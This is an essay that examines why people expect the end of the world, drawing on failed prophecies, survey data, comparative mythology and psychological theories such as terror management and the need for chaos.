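# Why People Keep Expecting the End of the World: Evolved Psychology or Response to Real Risk

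## What do people who expect the end of the world believe, and what could explain it?

People who expect the end of the world believe that the world, humanity or the present order will soon perish or change completely. Scholars call this belief apocalypticism, especially in its religious forms. Judaism, Christianity and Islam all have traditions that teach some form of it, and it also appears in political movements and scientific forecasts. Every predicted date that has arrived so far has passed without the world ending, and people keep predicting new ones.

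Predictions of the end have been failing for centuries. In the second century Montanus, a Christian prophet, declared that the New Jerusalem would come down on Phrygia, a region of what is now Turkey. In the nineteenth, the American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return in 1844. The Gospel Coalition Africa's *RaptureTok*, an evangelical commentary, mentions both men in discussing a much more recent case. In a podcast video from June 2025, the South African pastor Joshua Mhlakela said that Jesus had told him in a vision that he would come to take his church on 23 and 24 September. According to The Nightly's *If you’re reading this, the rapture probably didn’t happen*, Google users were by then searching for "rapture", the taking up of believers into heaven, more often than for Taylor Swift. Mhlakela then named 12–13 October 2026, and the Russian outlet AiF's *Пророчество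 пастора из ЮАР о конце света 12–13 октября не подтвердилось* (2026) reports that this prediction also failed.

Scientists have also set a date. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reaches an infinite population in late 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Since an infinite population is impossible, the curve could only show that growth would have to depart from its past pattern at some point, and it did. A date passing without doomsday therefore counts much more against Mhlakela,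 who meant his date literally, than against von Foerster.

### Four meanings of "the end"

People who talk about the end of the world often mean different events, as Mhlakela and von Foerster did. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the social psychologist Matthew Billet said people may mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into something better, or the physical destruction of the Earth by a comet or a solar flare. To explain the belief, four meanings need to be treated separately.

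In the sense most familiar from scripture, the end of the world is divine judgement followed by renewal. God ends the present order, judges humanity and restores the world for the righteous. Humanity survives this end, and a believer can look forward to it. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) explains in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that Christians who believed in immortal souls could not suppose that humanity would vanish. They thought it would survive the cataclysm and join God.

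Collapse is the rapid loss of a society's political order, population or complexity, which some people survive. The fall of the western Roman Empire is the usual example. A global catastrophe strikes most of the world at once and kills a large share of humanity, but not everyone. Large-scale nuclear war is the case people most often have in mind.

The idea that humanity could die out permanently is recent in the West. According to Torres, the Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought that all humans would one day disappear but would return as the cosmic cycle repeated, and Christianity later made even a temporary disappearance almost unthinkable. Western writers began to accept the possibility of permanent extinction only in the nineteenth century. Lord Byron imagined an Earth without people in his poem *Darkness* (1816), after the eruption of Mount Tambora had left Europe without a summer. In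 the 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and saw that it implied that Earth would become too cold to live on.

Whether a prediction of the end of the world has failed depends on what "the end of the world" means. Societies have collapsed many times, so someone who predicted the collapse of a particular one may have been right. No prediction of the last judgement or human extinction has yet come true, though no one would be left to confirm a correct prediction of extinction.

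### How many people expect it

The fullest recent study is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues, 2026), which reports six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a survey of 1,409 Americans. The psychologists publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan for the survey before they collected the data. They round the share who expect the world to end within their lifetime up to one third. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) gives the exact figure, 28.9 percent.

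An older poll covers far more countries. In March 2012, months before the supposed end of the Mayan calendar, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 16,262 adults in 21 countries. *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* (2012) reports that 14 percent agreed the world would end in their lifetime, including 4 percent who agreed strongly. The share was highest in Turkey and the United States, at 22 percent, followed by South Africa at 21, while it was 8 in Britain, 7 in Belgium and 6 in France. In Indonesia 19 percent expected the end in their lifetime but only 4 percent believed the Mayan prophecy, whereas 20 percent believed it in China, the highest share of any country polled. So people who expect the end do not necessarily accept whichever date is in circulation. Ipsos drew its respondents from an online panel and left out everyone over 64, which makes small differences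 between countries unreliable.

The questionnaire in Ipsos' *Mayan Prophecy* (2012) does not define "the end", so neither Ipsos nor its respondents had to settle what it meant. Two other surveys give an idea of how much the definition matters. In April 2022, Pew Research Center asked 10,156 US adults whether these were the end times, and also whether they expected Jesus to return. In *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries to rate, from 0 to 10, the chance that "our existing way of life" would end within a hundred years, and then the chance that humans would be "wiped out".

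| What people affirmed | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The world will end in my lifetime (Ipsos) | 21 countries, 2012 | 14% (US: 22%) |
| The world will end in my lifetime (Felton, on Billet's survey) | US, 2025 | 28.9% |
| We are living in the end times (Pew Research Center) | US, 2022 | 39% |
| Jesus will definitely or probably return in my lifetime (Pew Research Center) | US, 2022 | 10% |
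| At least a 50% chance that our way of life ends within 100 years (Randle and Eckersley) | US, UK, Canada, Australia, 2013 | 54% |
| At least a 50% chance that humans die out within 100 years (Randle and Eckersley) | US, UK, Canada, Australia, 2013 | 24% |

Many Americans told Pew that these are the end times, but most did not say that Jesus would return in their lifetime, and 27 percent said they did not know. Many of them must therefore think of "the end times" as an era of unknown length. Randle and Eckersley's respondents were more than twice as likely to put the chance of losing their way of life at 50 percent or more as they were to put the chance of extinction that high. A question that asks only about the end of the world does not separate people thinking of extinction from people thinking of the loss of their way of life.

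The table also does not show that belief in the United States rose from 22 to 28.9 percent between 2012 and 2025. Billet's team recruited from six groups (Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the nonreligious), some of them small minorities, so the sample probably does not represent the country as closely as Pew's does. It is also unclear how sincerely people mean such answers, which a later section discusses.

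### What believers think will cause it

Earlier psychologists had mostly measured how near people thought the end was. Billet and his colleagues suspected that this missed most of the variety, and they built a questionnaire with five dimensions, which UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* sets out:

- perceived closeness: how soon the end will come;
- anthropogenic causality: whether humans will cause it;
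- theogenic causality: whether God or another supernatural force will cause it;
- personal control: how much influence the respondent has over it;
- emotional valence: whether the end will be good or bad in the end.

In the main survey, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants judged how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10 percent of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

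People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. This goes against the common assumption that such people stop caring about the future. People who believed humans would cause the end also saw greater risk and were more willing to act. Those who believed God would cause it were less supportive of preventive measures, which makes sense if they think the outcome is up to God.

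Respondents in every religious group gave humans a part in the fate of the species, and Muslim participants had the highest average scores on all five dimensions, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). People who expect the end therefore do not divide neatly into a secular group that wants to act and a religious group that waits. One person can hold both secular and religious beliefs about the end, and these can favor different responses. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end would be a good thing were also more willing to take extreme action against global risks. The researchers could not explain this link, which remained after they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

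According to StudyFinds, beliefs about the end accounted for roughly 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is a respectable share for a survey of attitudes, but other factors account for most of the variation. The fear of particular risks may also come before the apocalyptic belief, since someone who finds pandemics and nuclear weapons frightening may conclude from them that the end is near. All the participants lived in the United States or Canada, so the study cannot show whether the expectation is universal.

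### Four accounts of the belief

On the **need account**, people expect the end because the belief gives them something they want, such as meaning or control, regardless of the facts. *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs* (Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge, 2019) argues that these beliefs have persisted partly because they help satisfy a need for meaning in life. Billet leans the same way, telling DW that people who see a role for themselves in the apocalypse, and a utopia after it, can bear threats that distress others. If this account is right, the belief should appeal most to people whose lives lack meaning or control, and it should comfort them.

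The **vigilance account** explains the expectation of the end of the world as a product of how humans detect threats. Humans, like other animals, evolved ways of detecting danger, which can give false alarms or miss real threats. Where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, natural selection favours a detector that goes off too often. The expectation of the end would then be a false alarm from a system that works well overall, and people could hold it without finding it comforting.

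According to the **bias account**, the belief is a by-product of mental shortcuts and of the way stories spread, and it does nothing useful for the people who hold it. People judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an example, and a frightening story may spread further than a dull one. Together, these tendencies could lead a population to expect disaster.

According to the **evidence account**, people expect the end of the world because they reasonably infer it from signs of real danger. The inference can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. Someone who expected nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, may have reasoned perfectly well.

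More than one of these explanations fits most real cases. Michael Mills, who has studied doomsday preppers (people who stockpile for a long disaster) for more than a decade, told Walker (2026), in *The internet's latest obsession*, that their fears are mostly "an overall reaction to uncertainty". Either a need for control or a sensitive alarm would produce that reaction. Mills adds that preppers' fears grew under Presidents Obama and Biden and subsided for some after Donald Trump won in 2016. The hazards did not change that much overnight, so the shift is hard to explain if fears follow the evidence.

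A similar difficulty arises with fear of artificial intelligence. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals may have been responding to the technology's large advances in those years, but conservatives lived with the same technology, so political allegiance or choice of news probably shaped the answers of at least one group.

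### Cause, function and justification

We can ask three separate questions about the belief: what causes it, what it does for the person who holds it, and whether it is justified, that is, whether that person has good reason to think it true. An answer to one does not settle the others, but people often combine them by describing the choice between these accounts as "evolved or rational?"

The philosopher David Hume made part of this separation in 1757. *The Natural History of Religion* distinguishes religion's "foundation in reason" from its "origin in human nature", and is mostly about the second. A belief's function is separate from both. For example, a woman might expect a nuclear war because she grew up near a missile base and heard the sirens every month. The belief's function is to give her a reason to keep the cellar stocked and a circle of friends who do the same. Whether she is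 justified depends on her evidence about arsenals, alert levels and the conduct of governments in a crisis, and not on the sirens, which would have frightened her just as much if the missiles had been dummies.

A belief can be both evolved and rational, because "evolved" describes what caused it and "rational" describes whether it is justified. Eyesight evolved, and most of what people see is really there. Calling a disposition evolved can also mean that it helped distant ancestors survive, but it may be useless or harmful now.

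The four accounts do not all answer the same question either. The need account explains the belief by its function and does not address the actual danger, such as how many warheads there are. The vigilance account attributes the belief to the past benefits of detecting danger. It implies that most alarms are false, but not that any particular one is. Defenders of the bias account offer a cause and deny that the belief has a function. The evidence account holds both that there are good reasons for the belief and that people hold it because of those reasons. The first claim can be true when the second is false. For example, a man may expect a catastrophe because a film scared him, at a time when there is good evidence for one that he has never looked at.

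## Do all cultures expect the world to end?

If people evolved a need that belief in the end of the world satisfies, or an alarm that makes them expect it, the expectation should turn up in most societies, including those that had never heard of the Bible. The historian W. Warren Wagar wrote in 1982 that "cultures without terminal visions of some kind have in all probability never existed." *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) quotes him to show that the followers of Harold Camping, a radio preacher who predicted the Rapture for 21 May 2011, were not abnormal. It adds that myths of the end follow a similar pattern in Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Zoroastrianism (the ancient religion of Iran), Hinduism, Babylon, Greece and Rome. But all of these arose between the Mediterranean and India, among peoples who traded with, conquered and borrowed from one another, so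 their similarity reveals little about the rest of humanity.

Wagar's "of some kind" also covers stories and beliefs that don't involve expecting the end soon, such as a flood that once drowned nearly everyone or a fire that will burn the world in some distant age. The encyclopedia article *End of the World, Religious and Philosophical Aspects of* uses "apocalyptic believers" only for those who think the end is imminent. It adds that the urge to work out a date was nowhere more intense than in Western Europe.

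### Witzel's two families of myth

Michael Witzel, a Harvard scholar of Sanskrit, denies that stories of the world's end are universal. Followers of the psychologist Carl Jung had argued that similar myths appear in distant places because all human minds share certain images, called archetypes. Witzel (2001), in *Comparison and Reconstruction*, replies that archetypes should then appear everywhere, and they do not. He compares whole mythologies, including the order of their episodes, using a method borrowed from historical linguists, who compare whole grammars to work out which languages descend from a common ancestor.

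Across Eurasia, North Africa and the Americas he finds one storyline, in which the universe comes into being, followed by generations of gods, then heroes, humans and royal families. The story "frequently" includes a violent end to the present world. He calls this mythology Laurasian and groups those of sub-Saharan Africa, New Guinea and Australia as Gondwana, after two ancient continents. He says the Gondwana stories mostly begin in a world that already exists and explain how people came to be in it. If he is right, some peoples inherited the idea that the world will end and others did not.

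In 2001 Witzel listed floods among the things missing from southern myths. He withdrew the claim in *Pan-Gaean Flood myths* (2010), having found flood stories across Africa, Australia and New Guinea, and said the standard folklore indexes had made them look rare. Stories of a future end could be missing from the records for the same reason.

The folklorist Tok Thompson, in his 2013 *Review of E.J. Michael Witzel, The Origins of the World’s Mythologies*, attacks Witzel's whole approach. He has studied the stories of the Dene and the Inuit, peoples of northern North America, and finds that they lack an end of the world and several other episodes of Witzel's storyline. Witzel still counts both peoples as Laurasian, arguing that they have forgotten parts of the story or that nobody recorded those parts, yet he classes the San of southern Africa, who have similar gaps, as Gondwana. Since he explains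 away missing endings in the north, he cannot use them as evidence in the south. Thompson's examples also count against Wagar, since the Dene and the Inuit appear to have no vision of the end.

Thompson also objects that people in different places can invent similar stories independently. On the earthquake-prone coast of the Pacific Northwest, people told of floods caused by dancing mountain dwarves, and these stories need not share an origin with Noah's. He doubts that anyone can reconstruct tales from 100,000 years ago when linguists reconstruct languages only to about 6,000 years ago. He also calls the book racist because it describes the myths of darker-skinned peoples in terms of "lacks" and "deficiencies".

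The folklorist Frog is kinder in *Religion beyond the Horizon of History*. He treats the theory as a speculative working model and notes that Witzel allows that new data might overturn it. But he also finds some of the sources weak. For Finnish myth, Witzel relied on the *Kalevala*, an epic that Elias Lönnrot composed from folklore in the nineteenth century, which makes the oral tradition look more orderly than it was. Frog leaves open whether the mythologies of the Uralic peoples, who include the Finns, have an end of the world at all. The regional contrast may hold as a tendency, but the evidence does not support a strict division between peoples with such stories and peoples without them.

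### What the motif databases can show

The Russian anthropologist Yuri Berezkin works from a catalogue of about 55,000 text summaries instead of choosing examples by hand. In *Manifestation of Worldviews in Traditional Narratives* (2018), he describes how he and his colleagues used it to tabulate the presence or absence of 2,450 motifs in 945 traditions. He then used statistics to find which motifs tend to occur together, and mapped them. He found that tropical Africa has many different myths about why people die but few about how the world began, which partly agrees with Witzel.

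Berezkin considers two explanations for such patterns. The functional explanation is that people tell stories that suit their circumstances, and the historical one is that they tell stories their ancestors brought with them. He prefers the historical explanation because the patterns do not follow climate, economy or political organisation. For instance, tropical Africa, Indonesia and Amazonia had similar farming, but Africa lacks the myths about the origin of crops that people tell around the Pacific. In *Genes and Myths*, Korotayev, Berezkin and colleagues also found that the distribution of motifs correlates rather closely with that of genetic lineages, as it would if migrants had carried both.

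The main pattern in these data explains only 2.6 percent of the variation among myths about death and 5.3 percent among myths about the world's origin. Berezkin measures how many different motifs a people has, which may have little to do with how much the stories matter to them. The Khoisan of southern Africa have practically one story about death, in which a hare garbles a message from the Moon, but collectors recorded it about as often as the many different death stories of East Africa's Bantu speakers. The data also cover Australia thinly.

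Berezkin mapped four groups of motifs, which concern death, human origins, the world's origin and the sky. None concerns the world's end. Berezkin and Duvakin's *World mythology and folklore* lists a motif of a fire caused by several suns, but defines it to mean that the world "was or will be (almost) burned". A count of the peoples who have this motif would therefore mix those who remember a fire with those who expect one.

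### One final end, or many

Miller and Mhlakela predicted an end that would come once and settle the fate of the good and the wicked. In *Cosmos, Chaos and the World to Come* (1993), the historian Norman Cohn argues that this idea had a specific origin. According to Kirkus Reviews, he found no final victory of good over evil in the beliefs of the Egyptians, the Mesopotamians or the Indians of the Vedic period. These peoples told of gods who fought chaos, such as Marduk in Babylon and Indra in India. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the gods in these older myths defend the order of the world without bringing it to a final end.

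Cohn credits the change to the Iranian prophet Zoroaster, whom he places between 1500 and 1200 BC. Zoroaster taught that the supreme god would one day destroy chaos and its human allies in a single great battle and make a world that was wholly good. Cohn argues that some Jewish groups and the first followers of Jesus took up this vision.

The dates are a problem for this thesis. Other scholars put Zoroaster as late as the sixth century BC. The fullest surviving descriptions of the end of the world in Zoroastrianism come from books that took their present form around the ninth century AD. By then Zoroastrians had lived beside Jews, Christians and Muslims for generations, so some of the borrowing may have gone the other way. The hymns that scholars usually attribute to Zoroaster are much older, but they only touch on a final renewal.

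Another objection is that the Jewish idea had roots of its own. *The Culture of Endings* (2014) traces it through the Hebrew prophets, beginning with Amos, who spoke of a "day of Yahweh" that would bring darkness, and then restoration for a remnant of the people. Amos preached in the eighth century BC, about two hundred years before the Persians ruled Jerusalem. But his "day" was a disaster for Israel and its neighbours, not the whole world. The Book of Daniel, with its succession of empires and a kingdom that never ends, took shape after centuries of Persian and Greek rule. Cohn may therefore be right about Iran's influence on the final stage of the idea but wrong to make Iran its only source. He also says almost nothing about Islam, as Anthony Campbell notes in his review of *Cosmos, Chaos and the World to Come*. The closest parallels to the Qur'an's Day of Judgement are probably in Judaism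 and Christianity rather than Iranian religion.

In some other traditions, the world ends more than once. In Hindu tradition, Shiva destroys the cosmos and Brahma creates it again. By the usual Hindu reckoning, the present age has more than 400,000 years left, so a believer who accepts that figure has no reason to expect the end soon. The Aztecs held that four earlier worlds, or "suns", had perished and that earthquakes would destroy their own, the fifth. They feared this could happen at the close of any 52-year cycle, when they put out their fires and waited for priests to kindle a new one. They believed that if the priests failed, the sun would not rise.

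Norse Ragnarök is harder to classify. Gods and monsters kill one another, and the earth burns and sinks into the sea, but then the earth rises again, green, and two surviving humans repopulate it. This happens once, as in the Christian version, but the old Norse poems do not present it mainly as a judgement on human conduct.

The destruction in the flood myths is usually in the past, although some of the myths contain a threat. The Andaman Islanders, in the Bay of Bengal, told Europeans that the creator Puluga drowned almost everyone for disobedience and that four people survived in a canoe. When the survivors' people later plotted to kill him, he warned that he would punish another such offence. Someone who believes this story does not expect the world to end, but might after a serious crime.

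### How contact blurs the evidence

Europeans wrote down the Andaman story after the British had settled the islands in the nineteenth century, and Witzel finds its biblical echoes striking. He nevertheless argues that southern flood myths are older than Christian or Muslim influence, partly because some details do not come from scripture, such as the floods in African and Australian myths that flow from a person's wounds or sores. According to Witzel, the Africanist Wim van Binsbergen instead proposes that flood stories reached sub-Saharan Africa from the north. The unusual details make it unlikely that missionaries introduced every version, but any particular version could still have come from them.

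Ragnarök raises the same problem. Snorri Sturluson, who wrote the fullest account around 1220, was a Christian, and Iceland had converted two centuries before. The Aztec evidence is much firmer, because Aztec sculptors carved the five suns on the great calendar stone before the Spanish arrived. But most of what we know about people's fears at the 52-year ceremony comes from Spanish friars and the people they interviewed.

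Contact can also change how near the end seems. Some peoples who had other reasons to want their world overturned learned from missionaries that the dead would soon rise, as the Xhosa did before their cattle killing of 1856–57 in southern Africa. In the preface to Stümer, Dunn and Eisler's *Worlds Ending. Ending Worlds* (2024), Robert Folger, who directs a research centre on the apocalypse at Heidelberg University, warns that the idea of the end of the world seems universal to Western academics partly because their own thinking has Jewish and Christian roots. He still finds it in many cultures, sometimes in the background and sometimes in sudden revolutionary movements.

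Christianity and Islam now reach almost every country, so modern surveys cannot separate their influence from older local beliefs. Ipsos found people in Indonesia and South Africa who expected the world to end in their lifetime, but it could not tell whether their ancestors would have said the same.

### From universality to evolution

Even if better records proved Wagar right, that would not show that the expectation is an adaptation, a trait that natural selection favoured because of what it did for those who had it. Human blood is red everywhere, but the colour is a useless by-product of the iron compound that carries oxygen. People everywhere see animals, houses and families come to an end, and they could reach the idea of a dying world by analogy. According to Witzel, Laurasian myth uses this analogy, treating the universe as a living body that is born, grows and decays.

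Proving Wagar wrong would not rule out an adaptation either. Human skin evolved to form calluses under friction, but people who do no rough work have none. A tendency to expect catastrophe might likewise appear only after a disaster or under oppression. That could explain why the Dene and the Inuit have no stories about the end of the world, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Its defenders have to name the conditions in advance, as we can for calluses, because otherwise the theory could fit any pattern of cultures with and without these stories.

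The belief in one final end is too recent to be an adaptation. Even by Cohn's early date, it is less than 4,000 years old, and humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history. *The Culture of Endings* describes the Aboriginal Australian Dreaming as a sacred time that stays present alongside everyday life, which is hard to reconcile with a last day. Living hunter-gatherers have histories as long as anyone else's and differ greatly among themselves, so they are an imperfect guide to ancient people. Still, if evolution contributed something, it was probably a more general disposition, which different cultures turned into different stories.

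This weakens the need account. People everywhere want meaning and control, but many have evidently found them in ancestors, ritual or the land without expecting the world to end. The account can explain why a person keeps the belief once it is available, but we need history to explain why it was available to Miller's followers and apparently not to the Dene. Berezkin likewise prefers historical to functional explanations, though he did not map myths about the end of the world.

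The distribution of end-of-the-world myths across cultures is weak evidence for or against the vigilance account. An oversensitive alarm could make people fear drought, sorcery or a neighbouring tribe without making them fear for the whole world. The account has to be tested by studying how people respond to threats.

The evidence fits the bias account better here, since the belief has clearly spread from one people to another. But conquest, conversion and migration spread it at least as much as any special appeal of frightening stories did, and spread by those means is not evidence for or against errors in thinking.

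The evidence account can explain some local stories, since people on an earthquake coast who tell of floods may be remembering real ones. But no ancient people had evidence that the whole world was about to end, so old religious stories of its end must go beyond what their believers had seen.

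## Does expecting the end satisfy a psychological need?

The history of religions may explain how the idea of one final end reached William Miller's followers, but not why they welcomed it. Defenders of the need account say that the belief rewards the people who hold it, and they have proposed at least five rewards: meaning, control, relief from the fear of death, status, and group membership. Good evidence for any of these would show that people who lack the reward are more likely to adopt the belief. It would also show that the belief then supplies the reward, which is harder to establish.

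### Meaning

In *The Sense of an Ending* (2000), a book of his 1965 lectures, the literary critic Frank Kermode argues that people live and die in the middle of a history whose beginning and end they never see. A story's ending lets the reader see what the earlier events were leading to. Kermode thinks people want the same from history, so they imagine an end for the world, usually near their own time. He calls this imagined end "a figure for their own deaths".

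If people want the pattern more than the facts, a failed date should not trouble them much, and Kermode gives many examples. When the world survived the year 1000, some people counted the thousand years from Christ's death instead of his birth, which gave 1033. Followers of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot, expected a crisis in 1260, and some cast the emperor Frederick II as the Beast of Revelation. They went on speculating after Frederick died in 1250. Kermode lists ten dates between AD 195 and 1666 that people chose for the end, and concludes that people can find a calculation to justify any date.

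A list of predictions leaves out everyone who made none, so it cannot show how common the need for an ending is. Kermode also admits that earlier historians exaggerated the terror of the year 1000. A bigger difficulty is that people can want an ending without expecting one soon. Kermode points out that people also find endings in novels, reigns and centuries. The poet W. B. Yeats thought that an age would end in 1927, but he did not take the old prophecies of fire and flood literally. If this satisfied his need for an ending, the need does not require a belief that the world is about to end.

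Kermode doubts that nuclear weapons make the modern age special. He thinks it "childish" to argue that bombs produce a more authentic feeling of crisis than the armies people once saw in the sky. He may be right about the feeling, but only the bombs are real, so the fear of them could be much better founded even if it feels the same.

In *Arguing the Apocalypse*, the rhetoric scholar Stephen O'Leary treats the end of the world as an answer to why a just God permits suffering. On this view, evil will last only for a fixed time, and the last judgement will bring justice. In *Covid-19 and the Apocalypse*, the psychiatrist Simon Dein (2020) finds the same answer in secular versions of the belief, where people expect a disaster to end an unjust economy.

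O'Leary's evidence consists of arguments that preachers and writers have made, so it doesn't show what their listeners gained. People also don't need to expect the end soon to explain suffering. A judgement a thousand years away would punish the wicked just as thoroughly, and people who believe in heaven and hell, or in karma, can explain suffering without any end of the world.

### Control and relief from uncertainty

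The neuroscientist Shmuel Lissek, working with Christian Grillon and other colleagues, found that people relax when an unpleasant experience, such as an electric shock, is predictable. In Scientific American's *Psychology Reveals the Comforts of the Apocalypse*, he suggests that a doomsday date eases the fear of death in the same way, by making the threat predictable.

Lissek's experiments tested shocks, not prophecies. When a signal comes before every shock, a volunteer knows that she is safe while the signal is off. A doomsday date gives the same assurance only to people who accept one, and only until the date comes near. Most believers probably don't accept a date, since far more Americans told Pew that these are the end times than expected Jesus to return in their lifetime. Someone who expects the end at an unknown time is more like a volunteer who gets shocks without warning.

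Lissek also suggests that preppers benefit from working towards a goal, which is a proven therapy in hard times, and that people who blame a cosmic order for the coming disaster feel less responsible for it. If preppers satisfy a need by gaining control and fatalists satisfy the same need by giving it up, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against the explanation.

Billet's suggestion that a personal role and a utopia afterwards make threats bearable is easier to test. His survey partly supports it, since people who viewed the end positively tolerated more risk, according to Petrova. But he also told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime fear global risks more than others do. The comfort seems to come from expecting a good outcome, while expecting a near end without one goes with more fear. The survey also cannot show whether the positive view or the calm came first,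 because naturally calm people may find a happy ending easier to believe in.

### Fear of death

People who think the Rapture is coming soon expect never to die, so terror management theory is an obvious candidate to explain their belief. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1980s. They hold that knowing they will die could terrify people, and that people control this terror by believing in a culture that promises some kind of immortality. The promise can be literal, as in heaven, or symbolic, as when a nation or a family outlives its members. Vail, Kosloff and colleagues (2012) use the theory to argue that religious beliefs appeal to people largely because they promise literal immortality, and that this appeal is more than a side effect of other pressures.

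In the standard experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about a neutral topic, such as watching television. After a short distracting task, they rate an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it, along with the person who wrote each. In 1994 Jeff Greenberg and his colleagues reported that Americans who had thought about death favoured the pro-American side more strongly. The theory's defenders take this as a sign that thinking about death makes people hold on to their worldview.

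Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, tried to repeat that experiment in 21 American laboratories with 2,220 participants. About half of the laboratories, chosen at random, followed a procedure developed with several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff caution that the effect may depend on the political climate. The laboratories collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and one of the original authors had said he or she would not run the study at that time.

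Three supporters of the theory, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski, objected that the organisers had departed from their own plan, which called for at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they dropped the smaller laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 rules for whom to include. Under 43 of them the data favoured no effect, and under the other two they favoured an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7. With nearly everyone included, the data were about ten times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it was the same in every laboratory. The selection that Chatard's team preferred left between 225 and 699 people, too few to settle the question.

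Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) also report a set of failed replications in *Not so terrifying after all?*, and *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 laboratories in 11 countries did confirm one step of the theory with 3,447 people, finding that such exercises bring death to mind. Researchers have had much more trouble showing that people then defend their worldview.

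Hundreds of older studies report positive results, but journals tend to publish positive results over negative ones. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, using several statistical methods to correct for this. The methods gave conflicting results. The reviewers concluded that some studies probably reflect a real effect, but that most were too small and many individual findings may be spurious.

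Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critical blog post, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. Based on the strength of the published results, it estimates that all such studies, including unpublished ones, would produce a significant result 11 percent of the time, with a range from 5 to 21 percent. Chance alone would produce one 5 percent of the time. On this reading, every published success could be a false positive, except for 15 results that are too strong for chance but might still come from errors or fraud. Given both readings, the safest conclusion is that any real effect is small and that nobody can yet say which studies found it.

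Psychologists have also studied how reminders of death affect beliefs about the end of the world. The reminders strengthened belief in biblical prophecies of the end among people high in religious fundamentalism but weakened it among people low in fundamentalism. This looks like people holding on to what they already believed, so even if the finding is reliable, it does not show a general need to expect the end.

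If belief calms the fear of death, very religious and firmly irreligious people should fear death least, and people who are unsure should fear it most. Jong, Ross and colleagues reviewed the studies in *The religious correlates of death anxiety* and found only a weak overall link between being religious and fearing death less. According to Reading Religion, Jong and the psychologist Jamin Halberstadt also doubt that people chronically fear death. The experiments give some reason for that doubt, since researchers have to remind participants of death first.

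### Grievance and status

Deprivation theories hold that people with little wealth, power or respect expect the present order to fall because they would gain from its fall. Matthias Riedl, a historian of political and religious thought whom Dein cites, traces the apocalypse to Jewish intellectuals under foreign rule, who rejected the present completely and looked forward to a future in which power would change hands. Christianity Today similarly argues that it is no wonder enslaved and colonised people in later periods turned to such visions. Its examples include Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher who led a rebellion in Virginia in 1831.

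Far more people have suffered oppression than have expected the world to end, and some comfortable people expect it too. Dein notes that *The Late Great Planet Earth*, a book that tied biblical prophecy to current events, had sold over 28 million copies by 1990, and its readers included a large part of the American middle class. Anthropologists answered such objections with the idea of relative deprivation, the gap between what people have and what they think they deserve. This idea makes the theory fit more cases, but almost anyone can feel such a gap, so a researcher who looks for one after a movement has formed will nearly always find it.

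O'Leary's approach adds persuasion as a missing step. Aggrieved people come to expect the apocalypse only after someone convinces them that it explains their grievance. According to *The Long View*, a review of his book, he assumed that apocalyptic talk is persuasive, so he studied the text, the speaker and the audience together.

More recent research concerns people who want the present order destroyed. Across eight studies of Americans, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, found that some people spread hostile rumours because they wish to "burn down" the political order and hope to gain status by doing so. This "need for chaos" arises when people with status-seeking personalities are socially marginalised. *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* describes it as a mindset that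 depends on circumstances, not a fixed trait, and adds that people may also develop it when they feel that others threaten their existing position.

An earlier version of the research, *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, reports that such motives have "some hold" on up to 40 percent of Americans, though "some hold" is a weak threshold. It also reports that people share the rumours to mobilise others against elites they dislike, not because they think the rumours are true. The research therefore better explains why people might spread a story of ruin than why they would believe it, and wanting the social order to fall is different from expecting it to fall.

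The need for chaos might still help explain why people in Billet's survey who welcomed the end were more willing to support extreme action. Someone with a need for chaos might like overthrowing the government for its own sake, but would have no obvious reason to want to spend a tenth of national income on prevention. Billet's team would have to measure both attitudes in the same people to find out.

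People can also gain status from the belief without destroying anything, because those with little standing elsewhere can see themselves as among the few who know what is coming. The social psychologist Karen Douglas told Scientific American that the conspiracy theorists she studies feel powerless, mistrust authority and "feel like they have knowledge that others do not." She suspects that some believers in an imminent apocalypse are similar.

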